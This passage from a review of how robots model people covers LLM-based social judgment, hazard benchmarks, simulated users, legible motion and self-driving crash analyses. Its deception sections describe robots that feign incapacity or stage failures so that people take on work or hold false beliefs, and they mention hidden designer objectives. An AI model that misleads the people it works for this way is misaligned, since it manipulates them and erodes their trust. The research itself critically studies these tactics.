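Feelings may be harder to predict than visible behaviour. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) found that language models could rate how engaged a person was in a conversation with a robot, but consistently failed to judge how strange the person found it. One of its two studies used a real robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had only four participants.

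### Reading people from a camera

Vision-language models take images or video as well as text, so they can use cues that a written description leaves out. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) tested one on recordings from a university café. A hidden researcher had steered a wheeled rubbish bin towards customers, including people who were busy or had their backs turned, to see how they would react.

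Simple software scanned the recordings for moments when a customer glanced at the robot, or when the robot came within 1.2 metres of someone who hadn't looked at it. It sent a short clip of each moment to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which described the person's behaviour and decided whether the robot should approach, leave or keep testing their interest. This took 129 requests to the model, compared with 487 for checking every visible person every two seconds.

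An expert who had helped label the original data reviewed 108 clips of people glancing at the robot. The descriptions were right 60% of the time and the chosen actions about 74% of the time. The actions could be right more often because there were only three to choose from, and a model can miss a brief glance and still judge correctly whether someone wants to throw something away.

The robot in this test had to infer what people wanted at that moment, while the planner at the sink had to predict what they would do after a particular action. A replayed recording can't show how people would respond to a robot's action, because the customers never respond to the model's choices. Bu and colleagues also warn that their measures of the model's uncertainty are not calibrated probabilities, so a planner couldn't safely use them to weigh risks. When the model gave conflicting interpretations, the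 robot fell back on testing the person's interest, which the expert judged appropriate in only 10 of 22 cases.

Judging distance from a camera image also remains difficult for small models. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) had three such models sort 1,243 images from a robot's camera into four levels of danger, based on how close people were. Before any extra training, the models were right 28% to 30% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%. Two missed more than 97% of the most dangerous scenes. The third caught 79% of them after some training and with a more detailed prompt, but it also raised many false alarms.

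These models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a robot. The result is weak evidence about the largest current models, which may do much better. But a large model running in a data centre may answer too slowly for a robot that is about to bump into someone, while a depth sensor can measure the distance directly.

### Noticing a hazard and acting on it

A robot can recognise a danger to someone and still carry on. In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave several models control of a simulated robot that had to cut fruit with a person in the way. The robot could ask for help to make the situation safe. GPT-4o mini correctly identified the danger in all 100 runs but never asked for help, and it finished every run in an unsafe state. The larger GPT-4o also identified the danger every time, but it asked for help in 88 runs and completed the task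 safely in 80.

Some failures were more basic. In another task, the robot had to move a power strip before watering a plant. GPT-4o mini identified the electrical danger in all 100 runs of one version. In 52 of those runs, though, its first plan was to put the power strip somewhere safe without picking it up, and all 52 ended unsafely.

These are older models, and newer ones may be better at turning a warning into a plan. The results still show why testing only whether a model can name hazards can make a robot look safer than it is. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a broader test of both recognising risks and following safety instructions, with text, images and video based partly on real injury reports. A robot needs to know that a wet floor is slippery and, separately, to predict whether a particular person will walk around it.

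### Simulated people in tests of household robots

Language models can also simulate the person when researchers test a robot. This is useful for household robots that act without being asked, because testing them properly with people could take weeks in each home. Researchers often replay a record of someone's routine instead and check whether the robot predicts the person's next action. But the record doesn't show how the person would respond to something the robot did, such as moving their cereal bowl.

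In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) compared two kinds of simulated person, both of which followed routines based on reports from real people. The scripted one kept to its routine, skipping anything the robot had already done and fetching objects from wherever the robot had left them. The adaptive one used GPT-4o mini to decide whether to accept what the robot had done, undo it, or move the object somewhere else.

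The researchers counted the actions the robot saved the person, subtracted the extra ones needed to undo its mistakes, and divided the result by the number the person would have taken alone:

| Robot's method | Scripted person | Adaptive person |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO (earlier method) | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK (earlier method) | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| GPT-4o mini predicting the next moves | 19.5% | −174.5% |
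| GAP (Patel and Chernova's method) | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| Robot that knows the person's routine in advance | 51.3% | 44.4% |

With GPT-4o mini as its human model, the robot scored −174.5%, even though the model had up to two weeks of the person's activity to work from. This score means that the robot created a net 174.5 extra actions for every 100 the person would have taken alone. The robot's mistakes changed the home, which led to more mistakes.

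GAP also uses GPT-4o mini, but only to group past actions into goals such as making breakfast. Other software learns the usual order of the steps, predicts which goal comes next, and avoids repeating a move the person has just rejected.

The results depend heavily on the simulated person. STREAK looks better than SLaTe-PRO with the scripted person, but with the adaptive one it more than doubles the person's work. A real person would presumably switch the robot off long before that, so the large negative scores partly reflect a simulated person who never does. Patel and Chernova tested no real users and say that studies with people should check their simulation.

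One way to avoid unwanted help is to ask first. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained a simulated household robot to decide when to ask the person what they are doing or what they need. It helped simulated people more accurately than robots that always acted on their best guess. The researchers scored the trade-off between accuracy and interruptions as

accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

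A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking questions scores 0.6. A robot that asks at every second step has to be right more than 90% of the time to beat that, and one that asks at every step scores only 0.5 even if it is always right. This formula may suit a robot fetching cups, but it gives no extra credit for a question that prevents an injury.

Researchers can check a simulated person against the results of past experiments with people. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) proposes rebuilding published experiments for language-model participants and testing for each original effect separately. The paper isn't about robots, but the utensil-passing experiment would make a good test case. A simulated person who has just fetched the whisk should probably let the robot pass the knife, since all five real people did.

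### Robots run by a single learned policy

The robots in the earlier sections have a human model that a designer can identify. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind in November. The company's *Gemini Robotics* page says that its robotics model can coordinate with humans and other robots.

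In its simplest form, such a policy is

u_R = π(images, instruction)

Nothing in this formula predicts what the person will do, but the network may still have learned to anticipate people. If its training examples show a robot slowing down whenever someone reaches across the table, it can learn to do the same. That could work well even if the network never represents where the hand will go next.

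Researchers do not yet know whether large robot policies contain anything like a human model. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, write that developers train most of these policies to perform tasks, not for how people perceive the robot's behaviour. They ask whether training could still produce movements that people find easy to read. Only a few studies have begun to examine what these networks represent internally.

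The training data may also leave out much of what a human model needs. Sinha and colleagues say that current datasets focus on experts completing tasks successfully, and they call for more examples of failures and of natural interaction between people and robots. A policy trained only on successes would have few examples of how people react to a robot's mistakes, so it would be unlikely to learn that people are more likely to fetch the knife themselves after the robot fumbles the scissors.

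An explicit human model makes a robot's predictions about people easier to check. An engineer can read the planner's estimate of how likely someone at the sink is to accept the knife after a fumble, compare it with the 2 in 20 who did, and correct it. With a single learned policy, the engineer would have to change the person's behaviour and see whether the robot's movements change too, which can show that the robot reacts to people but not which responses it predicts.

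Some robots can state their reasoning in words before they move, so a designer could have them write down a prediction about the person. But Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot's movements can fail to match its stated reasoning, so the written prediction may have little connection to what the robot does next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, in which the robot reasons about hazards before it acts and can also trigger separate low-level systems for functions such as avoiding collisions.

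## Robot actions that inform or mislead people

The best-response model of driving assumes that the person already knows what the robot car is about to do. In practice, people have to guess a robot's plan, often from the way it moves. Dragan models this guess in the same way that a robot guesses a person's goal. The person expects the robot to be noisily rational, and updates a belief about its hidden aim, θ_R, after seeing what it does:

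new belief in θ_R ∝ old belief in θ_R × exp(reward of the robot's actions if θ_R is its aim)

A robot with this model can work out what each possible movement would lead someone to believe. It can then choose a movement that informs or misleads them.

### Movements that reveal a goal

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand bottle of two that stand close together. The most efficient path starts almost straight ahead, so at first it looks much the same for either bottle. If that opening movement scores only 0.5 points better as a reach for the right-hand bottle than as a reach for the left, a person who started at 50–50 becomes 62% sure that the robot is reaching for the right-hand one. If the arm first swings out to the right and the gap grows to 2 points, the person becomes 88% sure.

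Researchers call the efficient path *predictable* and the exaggerated one *legible*. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) defines predictable motion as what a person would expect if they already knew the goal. Legible motion is meant to help someone who doesn't know the goal guess it early. In Dragan's work with a robot arm, people identified the goal sooner when the arm exaggerated its path. They also judged the robot's confidence by the timing of its movements.

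Exaggeration can also show people what a robot has inferred they want. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot control a movement together, and the robot exaggerates its motion towards the object it predicts the person wants. This reduced people's effort by 27% in a study with a physical robot and by 47% in a simulation study. According to the paper, people let the robot take over sooner because they could see when its prediction was correct.

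A person has to be watching a robot's motion to learn from it. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that the effects of legible motion in hallways depend on whether the person is distracted and on which intention the robot reveals. Someone walking towards a robot may care more about which side it will pass on than about where it is going.

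### Plans whose first step gives away the rest

Sometimes the person knows the goal but not how the robot will reach it. If a robot has to visit five places, for example, a partner may need to know the order. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan *t-predictable* if someone who has seen its first t actions can guess the remaining ones. For a plan a₁, …, a_T with starting state S and overall goal G, the score is

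P_t = P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, aₜ)

Under noisy rationality, this equals

exp(−β × cost of the remaining actions) ÷ Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible way to finish)

If β = 1 and the most efficient first step leaves two good ways to finish, with costs of 10 and 10.2, an observer gives the lower-cost one a probability of only 55%. If the robot instead takes a slightly wasteful first step that leaves finishes with costs of 10 and 13, the lower-cost one gets 95%. The robot searches for the whole plan with the highest score, so it may change the end as well as the beginning.

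Fisac and colleagues tested this online with 200 people, who saw zero, one or two of a robot's moves between targets and then predicted the rest. People who saw one move predicted best when the robot had planned for an observer who sees one move. Across the layouts, the formula's predicted success rate correlated with people's actual success rate at 0.87.

In a second experiment, 14 people used a phone to steer a small toy robot around a room while a larger robot visited five targets by itself. They had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before the larger robot did, so they needed to guess its route. They succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot's first move made the rest of its route easy to predict, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with that robot to working with one that took the shortest route.

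When the robot planned for an observer who would see two moves, its odd first moves frustrated some online participants, especially those who saw fewer than two. One wrote that the robot "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose".

### When a helpful robot keeps quiet

Revealing information takes time and can disrupt the task, so it isn't always worthwhile, even when the robot and the person want the same thing. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023), 13 people built towers of six blocks with a robot arm. The arm could lift any block for some towers and only small blocks for others, but nobody told the participants which.

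A transparent robot chose blocks that revealed its ability, while an opaque robot chose the same block regardless of its ability. Participants identified the transparent robot's ability 75% of the time and the opaque robot's 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They still scored significantly higher with the opaque robot, and had no clear preference between the two.

The scoring explains much of this. The team gained 0.5 points when both partners picked the same kind of block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, while each taller block added only 0.1. A mismatch therefore left the team a full point worse off than a match, which is more than an entire tower of tall blocks could add. In simulations, withholding information was more often the best policy when the task was short or the person learned slowly. Over a longer task, the robot has more time to benefit from what its partner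 has learned.

### Four models of a person who doesn't know the robot's aim

The opaque robot leaves people uncertain, but a robot whose aims differ from theirs may do better by giving them a false belief. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, compare four models of a person who doesn't know the robot's reward:

- **The person already knows the robot's aim.** The robot has nothing to gain from acting a part, so it plays its half of an ordinary Nash equilibrium.
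- **The person will believe anything.** The robot picks whichever false aim would suit it best and assumes that the person accepts it.
- **The person reasons fully.** They update their belief from the robot's actions, and they know that the robot may be choosing those actions to influence them.
- **The person trusts the robot.** They also learn from its actions, but assume that it acts as if they already knew its aim.

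"Trust" here means taking the robot's behaviour at face value. It is different from believing that the robot can carry a wine glass.

Suppose a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. In each round, only one of them can carry plates, and at most two. Each gains 1 point for every plate on the table at the end. Whoever carries u plates in a round loses θu² points, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person doesn't know the robot's θ.

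If the robot brings all four plates, its reward is 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person gets 4. If it brings one plate and stops, and the person then brings two, the robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person gets 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. By stopping after one plate, the robot gains 0.4 points, but the person loses 2 and the table has three plates instead of four.

The trick works on a trusting person because of what they expect a straightforward robot to do. The second plate adds 1 point but subtracts another 3θ, so a straightforward robot would bring two plates whenever θ is below 1/3. When the person sees only one plate, they conclude that the robot's θ is at least 1/3, so carrying must be hard for it.

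Someone who reasons fully knows that the robot might be holding back. Bringing one plate and stopping is worth 3 − θ to the robot if the person takes over, compared with 4 − 8θ for carrying everything, so pretending pays whenever θ is above 1/7. A single plate is therefore weaker evidence to this person. If they began by thinking that carrying was probably easy for the robot, it won't convince them:

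| Robot's model of the person | Robot's plates | Person's plates | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows the robot's aim | 2, then 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Will believe anything | 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Reasons fully | 2, then 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

Careful reasoning doesn't always protect people, though. If they initially thought every θ from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, even a person who reasons fully would take over after a single plate. In the example, the person would also get 2 points either by bringing two plates or by letting the robot bring one more, so whether the trick works depends on which option they choose.

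### Pushing a table the wrong way

Misleading someone can also leave them better off. Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal. Both aimed to have the table there after 10 seconds while saving effort, but the robot gave saving effort much more weight than the person thought.

A robot with the trusting model began by pulling the table away from the goal. The simulated person concluded that the robot gave little weight to getting the table there, and pushed harder. This lowered the total cost for both the robot and the person, compared with either of the first two models.

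The person probably benefited because their initial view of the robot was so mistaken. Their first estimate of how heavily the robot penalized effort was typically about 50 times too low, so they were leaving it work that it wasn't going to do. The strange pull misled them about how much weight the robot gave the goal, but it also stopped them from relying on the robot.

When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the robot wasted effort pulling the table the wrong way and could do worse than with either of the other models. Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot that is unsure about a person should start by assuming that the person learns quickly, because it then makes fewer of these wasted movements.

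They also tested the idea on 10 volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance an upright pendulum on a simulated cart. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. In five trials it always helped, and in another five it began by tipping the pendulum over so that the person would take charge. The robot followed a simple rule based on the trusting model instead of computing a full plan.

People controlled the cart significantly more of the time with the misleading robot, but the pendulum stayed up significantly less of the time. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright was 5.60 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the misleading one, although both had that goal. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well.

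The survey shows that the robot misled people about its goal. Their false belief may not be why they worked harder, because a falling pendulum needs more correction whatever people believe about the robot.

### Misleading people for their own good

Losey and Sadigh see a use for this kind of deception in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can leave the patient with little to do. Deception is easier to justify here than with the plate-carrying robot because the patient wants to recover, even if they would rather rest right now. But it may not be necessary. If tipping the pendulum makes people work harder only because the task is harder, a therapist could tell the patient in advance that the robot will sometimes push the wrong way. Robots can also reduce overreliance in other settings without deception, by announcing that they are about to help less.

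There was a more urgent reason for the robot to fumble the scissors at the sink, because a dropped knife can injure someone. The fumble was staged, but it steered people towards the right decision.

Even so, the robot could tell people about the problem, leave the knife in the tray, or show through movement that it can't handle the knife. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) cites earlier work on robots that use motion to show that they can't do a task. The fumble would be worth considering only if people ignored these honest alternatives.

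### When people find out

Experiments in which people notice the deception suggest that it can be harmful. In *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025), 48 people bet chocolate coins on a card game, with one lamp-like robot as the dealer and another as an adviser. For half of the participants, the adviser was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round, so they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned to each other and celebrated.

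Sixteen of those 24 people said in interviews that the adviser had worked with the dealer to deceive them, and only two called it a mistake. Although the adviser had given them nine good tips and only one bad one, they rated it as less warm and less competent than the other group did. They also had significantly more negative attitudes towards robots in general. Losing the coins may explain some of this, and the effect may be temporary, since the researchers asked straight after the game. The results may also apply less to a household robot that fumbles on purpose, because it wouldn't normally celebrate afterwards.

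In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that copied the street vendors who keep whisking a cone away from the customer. Each of 90 participants took a toy cone once in a normal handover and once after a series of tricks. They enjoyed the tricks more than the normal handover and found the robot more competent, but they rated it as less reliable, less ethical and less safe, even though the tricks were an obvious joke. Making the routine half or twice as long did not significantly change these ratings, and catching the cone did not significantly change how safe people felt.

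These results are consistent with *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025), which reviewed 16 studies and found that the effects of deception ranged from eroded trust to better engagement and performance.

The lookahead robot's advantage at the sink was less than 3 points per person. If someone discovers that it fumbles on purpose and later turns down its help with three utensils it could have passed, each worth a point, the loss outweighs that advantage. A designer who scores only one session will miss this later loss.

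Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, raises the broader concern that deceptive robots could weaken the trust people need to cooperate with each other. The card game provides some evidence for the first step, that losing trust in one robot can reduce trust in robots generally, but no evidence on whether people would then trust each other less.

### Whose aims the robot serves

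The planner that encourages a patient to exercise can use the same mathematics to get a person to carry plates that the robot could easily have carried itself. A robot doesn't get tired, so the penalty for its "effort" is a number that someone chose, perhaps to save battery power or reduce wear. Raising that penalty can lead the planner to choose actions that mislead the robot's owner.

*Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026) describes Sætra's related concept of "strategic robot failure", in which designers engineer apparent mistakes to achieve hidden objectives. Sætra warned about the ethics of this. The main concern is the hidden objective, since a deliberate fumble could look exactly the same whether it is meant to protect someone's fingers or to get them to buy a better gripper.

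A robot can also manipulate people without faking a failure, by suggesting that it has feelings to consider. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) discusses a harmless example, in which a cleaning robot asked a person to move by saying "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job".

In *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, Carli and Najjar (2021) argue that designers who focus on increasing people's trust interfere with how those people form their own will. They recommend aiming for the minimum trust that a task requires, and making robots more trustworthy instead of making them look that way. The second recommendation counts against robots that fail on purpose to lower excessive trust, because a staged failure gives people false evidence about what the robot can do, although the first could be used to defend such robots.

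People can hold humans as well as the robot responsible for a robot's deception. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) asked people about several kinds of robot deception, including a house-cleaning robot hiding that it was recording video. According to a commentary from QUT, an Australian university, 80.1% of respondents also blamed the house's owner or the robot's programmer.

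The TED_HRI Workshop's *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026) argues for controlled deception that benefits people and respects their autonomy, particularly that of patients, children and older people. Asking for consent is the obvious way to respect autonomy, but it can make the deception less effective. Someone who has agreed that a robot may sometimes pretend has a reason to doubt its actions, and so becomes more like the fully reasoning person with the plates. Consent does not always have this effect, since a patient who has agreed to a robot arm that sometimes resists still has to push against it.

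## What happens when the robot's model of people is wrong

A planner picks the action that works best for the person in its human model, and the real person may behave differently. Researchers call this mismatch *model misspecification*. It can take several forms:

| What the model gets wrong | Robot's prediction | Robot's plan | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal: someone is walking to the window | They are going to the desk | Cross in front of the window | A collision |
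| A missing option: someone steps around a spill that the robot can't see | They will walk straight on | Pass close beside the straight path | A collision |
| A change of mind: a cook switches from a smoothie to a parfait | They will finish the smoothie | Keep preparing the smoothie | Wasted food and effort |
| Attention: someone hasn't noticed the robot | They will step aside | Keep going | The robot runs into them |
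| An unusual person: a driver makes a U-turn from the right-hand lane | The car will stay where it is | Drive on at full speed | A serious crash |

A robot can usually correct a wrong guess about a person's goal if the right one is on its list of possible goals, because Bayes' rule shifts its belief as the person moves. If the right goal isn't on the list, more evidence can make the error worse. Suppose the list contains only the desk and the door, and the person heads for a window near the desk. If each step is 1.6 times as likely for someone going to the desk as for someone going to the door, five steps raise the robot's belief in the desk from 50% to 91%. The planner at the sink had a similar gap. It treated a refused whisk as a sign of distrust, and its model didn't include the shape of the handle.

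### Three crashes involving self-driving cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when it detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

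The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded its record of her movement whenever the label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It therefore predicted for about four seconds that she would stay still or move along the next lane, although she was walking across the road. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

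At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software first predicted that she would be fully in the car's path. By then, the car could no longer stop in time within its programmed braking limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. After the pause, the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

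A correct prediction might have prevented the crash. The car was roughly 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake imply that the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

However, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by a personal phone. The operator had looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety procedures, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The system's failure to predict the pedestrian's path appears only in the findings, as a limitation whose risk Uber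 had not managed adequately. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber made both available again and changed its software to keep an object's movement history when the object's label changes.

In the second crash, another driver broke a reasonable expectation. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* concerns a collision on 3 June 2022, when a driverless Cruise car was turning left in San Francisco. According to IMPO's *Cruise Updates Software for Autonomous Vehicles After Wreck*, the car predicted that an oncoming car would turn right into its path. The oncoming car was travelling at about 64 km/h in a lane with a 40 km/h limit. The Cruise car braked hard during its turn to avoid a head-on crash, but the two cars still collided, and Reuters reported two injuries.

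Cruise acknowledged that its software might not have predicted the other car's sudden change of path or reacted well enough to it. But the police put most of the fault on the other driver, who was speeding in a right-turn lane. Most drivers in such a lane turn right, so the prediction was reasonable even though it was wrong.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a crash in which prediction played a more direct role. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. The company found that its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" when a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped. Above 64 km/h, the robotaxi could plan for the car to keep pulling out and be unable to respond in time when it stopped. Zoox updated its vehicles within nine days. This is the company's own account, but it had little reason to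 invent a defect in its software.

### Lowering confidence after a surprise

A driver who creeps forward may well pull out, so the Zoox robotaxi needed to predict this without overconfidence. Fisac and colleagues let a robot adjust its confidence in its model of a person by treating β in the noisy-rationality formula as a hidden state. They interpret β as a measure of how well the model explains what the person is doing. Someone who steps around a spill is behaving sensibly, but the model explains their movement badly if it doesn't include the spill.

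After each action, the robot updates its belief about β by Bayes' rule. Suppose β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, and the person has two options whose values differ by 2 points. They then take the worse option 12% of the time at β = 1 and 45% of the time at β = 0.1. If the robot sees them take it, its belief that β is 1 falls to

(0.5 × 0.12) ÷ (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 21%

A second surprise lowers the belief to 7%. The robot's forecast becomes less certain as well:

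| Surprises so far | Belief that β = 1 | Predicted chance of another surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 21% | 38% |
| 2 | 7% | 43% |

For a walking person, a low β makes many directions almost equally likely, so the forecast spreads out and the robot keeps farther away. The robot regains confidence more slowly than it loses it. After two surprises in this example, the person would have to take the better option six times in a row to bring the belief back above 50%. Fisac and colleagues also let the belief drift slowly back towards equal probabilities, so old surprises count for less.

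They tested the method by replaying 48 paths walked by 16 people while a simulated drone flew through the same space. One drone updated β as it flew. Two others kept it fixed, one at 10 (very confident) and the other at 0.05 (very unsure).

When people walked straight to a goal that the drone's model included, all three drones performed about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the model didn't include, the adaptive drone kept farther from them than the other two did and reached its own goal sooner. In the third test, people visited two goals that the model included, then walked back to the start, which it didn't include as a goal. All three drones kept a similar distance from people, but the adaptive one finished several seconds faster.

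The recorded walkers couldn't react to the simulated drone. The method's safety guarantee also depends on how accurate its predictions are. The drone rejected any path with more than a 1% predicted chance of a collision, but it estimated this chance using only the most dangerous moment on the path. If ten moments each carry a 1% risk, the risk for the whole path could be from 1% to 10%. Fisac and colleagues accept this optimistic estimate because the drone keeps replanning as the person moves.

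### How long a robot takes to notice

A robot can keep acting on bad predictions until it has enough evidence to doubt its model. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) worked out how long this can take by treating the robot's belief as part of the state and searching for the human movements that would change it fastest or slowest.

In a simulated bookshop, the robot expected a person to walk to the door, and observed them about every 0.45 seconds. It initially gave its model a 50% chance of being right. Even if the person moved in the way that would most clearly expose the error, the robot took 0.9 to 2.72 seconds to become 90% sure that its model was wrong. At the simulated walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person could cover 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time. A real person has no reason to move that way, so the delay would often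 be longer.

The robot could notice its error quickly in the open area near the door, where the person could walk away from the door. In a cramped corner, the error was harder to notice because any route around the furniture could lead to the door or somewhere else. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend more caution in tight spaces.

A robot that starts out confident in its model of a person takes longer to detect that the model is wrong. In the two-option example, a robot that starts out 50% sure that β = 1 needs two surprises to become 90% sure that β is low, while one that starts out 90% sure that β = 1 needs four.

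Acting on a prediction too early can cause a collision. In another of their simulations, a robot car had to turn left at a junction, and an oncoming driver might turn or go straight. The car first followed a plan that was safe in both cases, then switched to a plan for whichever case seemed more likely.

With a switching time of about 0.33 seconds, the robot had collisions if it began by considering the driver's two possible goals equally likely or by favouring the wrong one. The researchers calculated the longest time the robot might need to become 90% sure of the driver's goal, and delayed the switch until then. With this delay, the cars stayed more than half a metre apart on average. When the robot began by considering the goals equally likely, it finished an average of 3.4 metres from its own goal, compared with 6.9 metres for a car that guarded against both possibilities throughout.

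### Drivers who are rare in the data

A neural network that predicts ordinary traffic well can still fail when a driver does something rare in its training data. Nakamura and Bansal's *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) adds a confidence check to Trajectron++, a network that predicts a range of steering and acceleration for each driver. If a driver does something to which the network had assigned a low probability, the software widens the range to as much as about six times its original width.

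They tested the check on two recorded traffic scenes, adding a simulated robot car travelling at 21 metres per second. In one scene, a car began a U-turn from the right-hand lane, although the network had predicted that it would stay still or move slowly. Without the check, the robot car detected the danger only 10 metres before the stop line. It needed 22 metres to stop even at maximum braking, so it ended up in the middle of the junction and hit the other car. With the check, it detected the danger 52 metres before the line and stopped safely.

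In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign while the cars around them stayed put. The network uses nearby cars as clues, so it predicted that this driver would stay put too. Again, the robot car avoided a crash only when it used the confidence check.

Nakamura and Bansal chose two scenes where they expected the network to do badly, and adjusted the minimum confidence by hand until the car was safe in both. The tests show that the check can prevent a crash, but not how often it would prevent crashes or cause unnecessary braking in ordinary traffic.

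### People who change their minds

Lowering β doesn't help much when a cook switches recipes, because a robot that expects almost anything can't tell which ingredient to prepare next. It needs to recognise the new goal, and its earlier observations can make that harder.

Suppose a robot is unsure whether a cook is making a smoothie or a parfait. The cook takes five actions that are each three times as likely if the goal is a smoothie, then switches to actions that are each three times as likely if the goal is a parfait. If the robot assumes that the goal never changes, it needs to see six of the new actions before it considers the parfait more likely. If it allows a 5% chance of a switch before every action, it needs to see only three.

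Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a robot that also works out which earlier actions are still relevant. It keeps several possible sets of the cook's past actions and compares them with known ways of making each recipe. If none of the sets fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the cook has switched recipes. It then gives priority to past actions that many recipes share, such as chopping fruit. The robot also tends to do these shared steps itself, leaving the cook to take the actions that reveal the new recipe.

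The researchers tested the new method with simulated cooks on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. When the cook switched recipes, the robot settled on the right one sooner and wasted fewer steps than with a Bayesian method that allowed for goal changes but used only recent actions. In a demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The new method detected the change when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, while the Bayesian method had trouble detecting it until the final step.

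The method needs a full list of possible goals, so it would have trouble with a cook who invents a dish. It also assumes that the person and the robot take turns. Ghose and colleagues report that, with a powerful graphics card, the robot needed 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action. That may be fast enough for fetching yogurt but is much too slow for avoiding a collision.

### People who ignore the robot

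Robots that rely on people to make room can be dangerous around someone who is looking at a phone. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, consider people who either haven't noticed the robot or won't help avoid a collision. In simplified form, their human model assumes that a walker minimises

distance from the goal + effort + a × penalty for being near the robot

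where a is 1 for a concerned person and 0 for an unconcerned one. The robot watches how the person moves and updates its belief about a by Bayes' rule.

In a small demonstration, a wheeled robot using the method distinguished between the two kinds of behaviour. By the researchers' measure, it deviated 62% more from its shortest path when the person was unconcerned.

The robot learns quickly. The model gives equal weight to deliberate and random movement, and a walker has 25 possible actions. If a person takes the action that is best for a concerned walker but not for an unconcerned one, the robot's belief that they are concerned jumps from 50% to 96%. The robot could therefore misjudge someone who hasn't seen it but happens to step aside to look at a shelf. Mistaking an attentive person for an inattentive one makes the robot take a detour, while the opposite mistake can cause a collision,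 so it seems safer for the robot to start by assuming that a person is probably inattentive.

### Explicit models and models learned from data

Designers can avoid some wrong assumptions about people by training a neural network to predict people's actions, without specifying what those people want. Swamy and colleagues compared this approach with an explicit model, the best-response model, with a driver's reward weights learned from data. They also tested a method that learned the robot's own policy without predicting the driver.

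In one simulation, a robot car had to leave its lane because of slow or stopped trucks ahead. The best plan was to merge in front of another driver, who would slow down to make room. Both predictive models began with data from a driver alone on the road.

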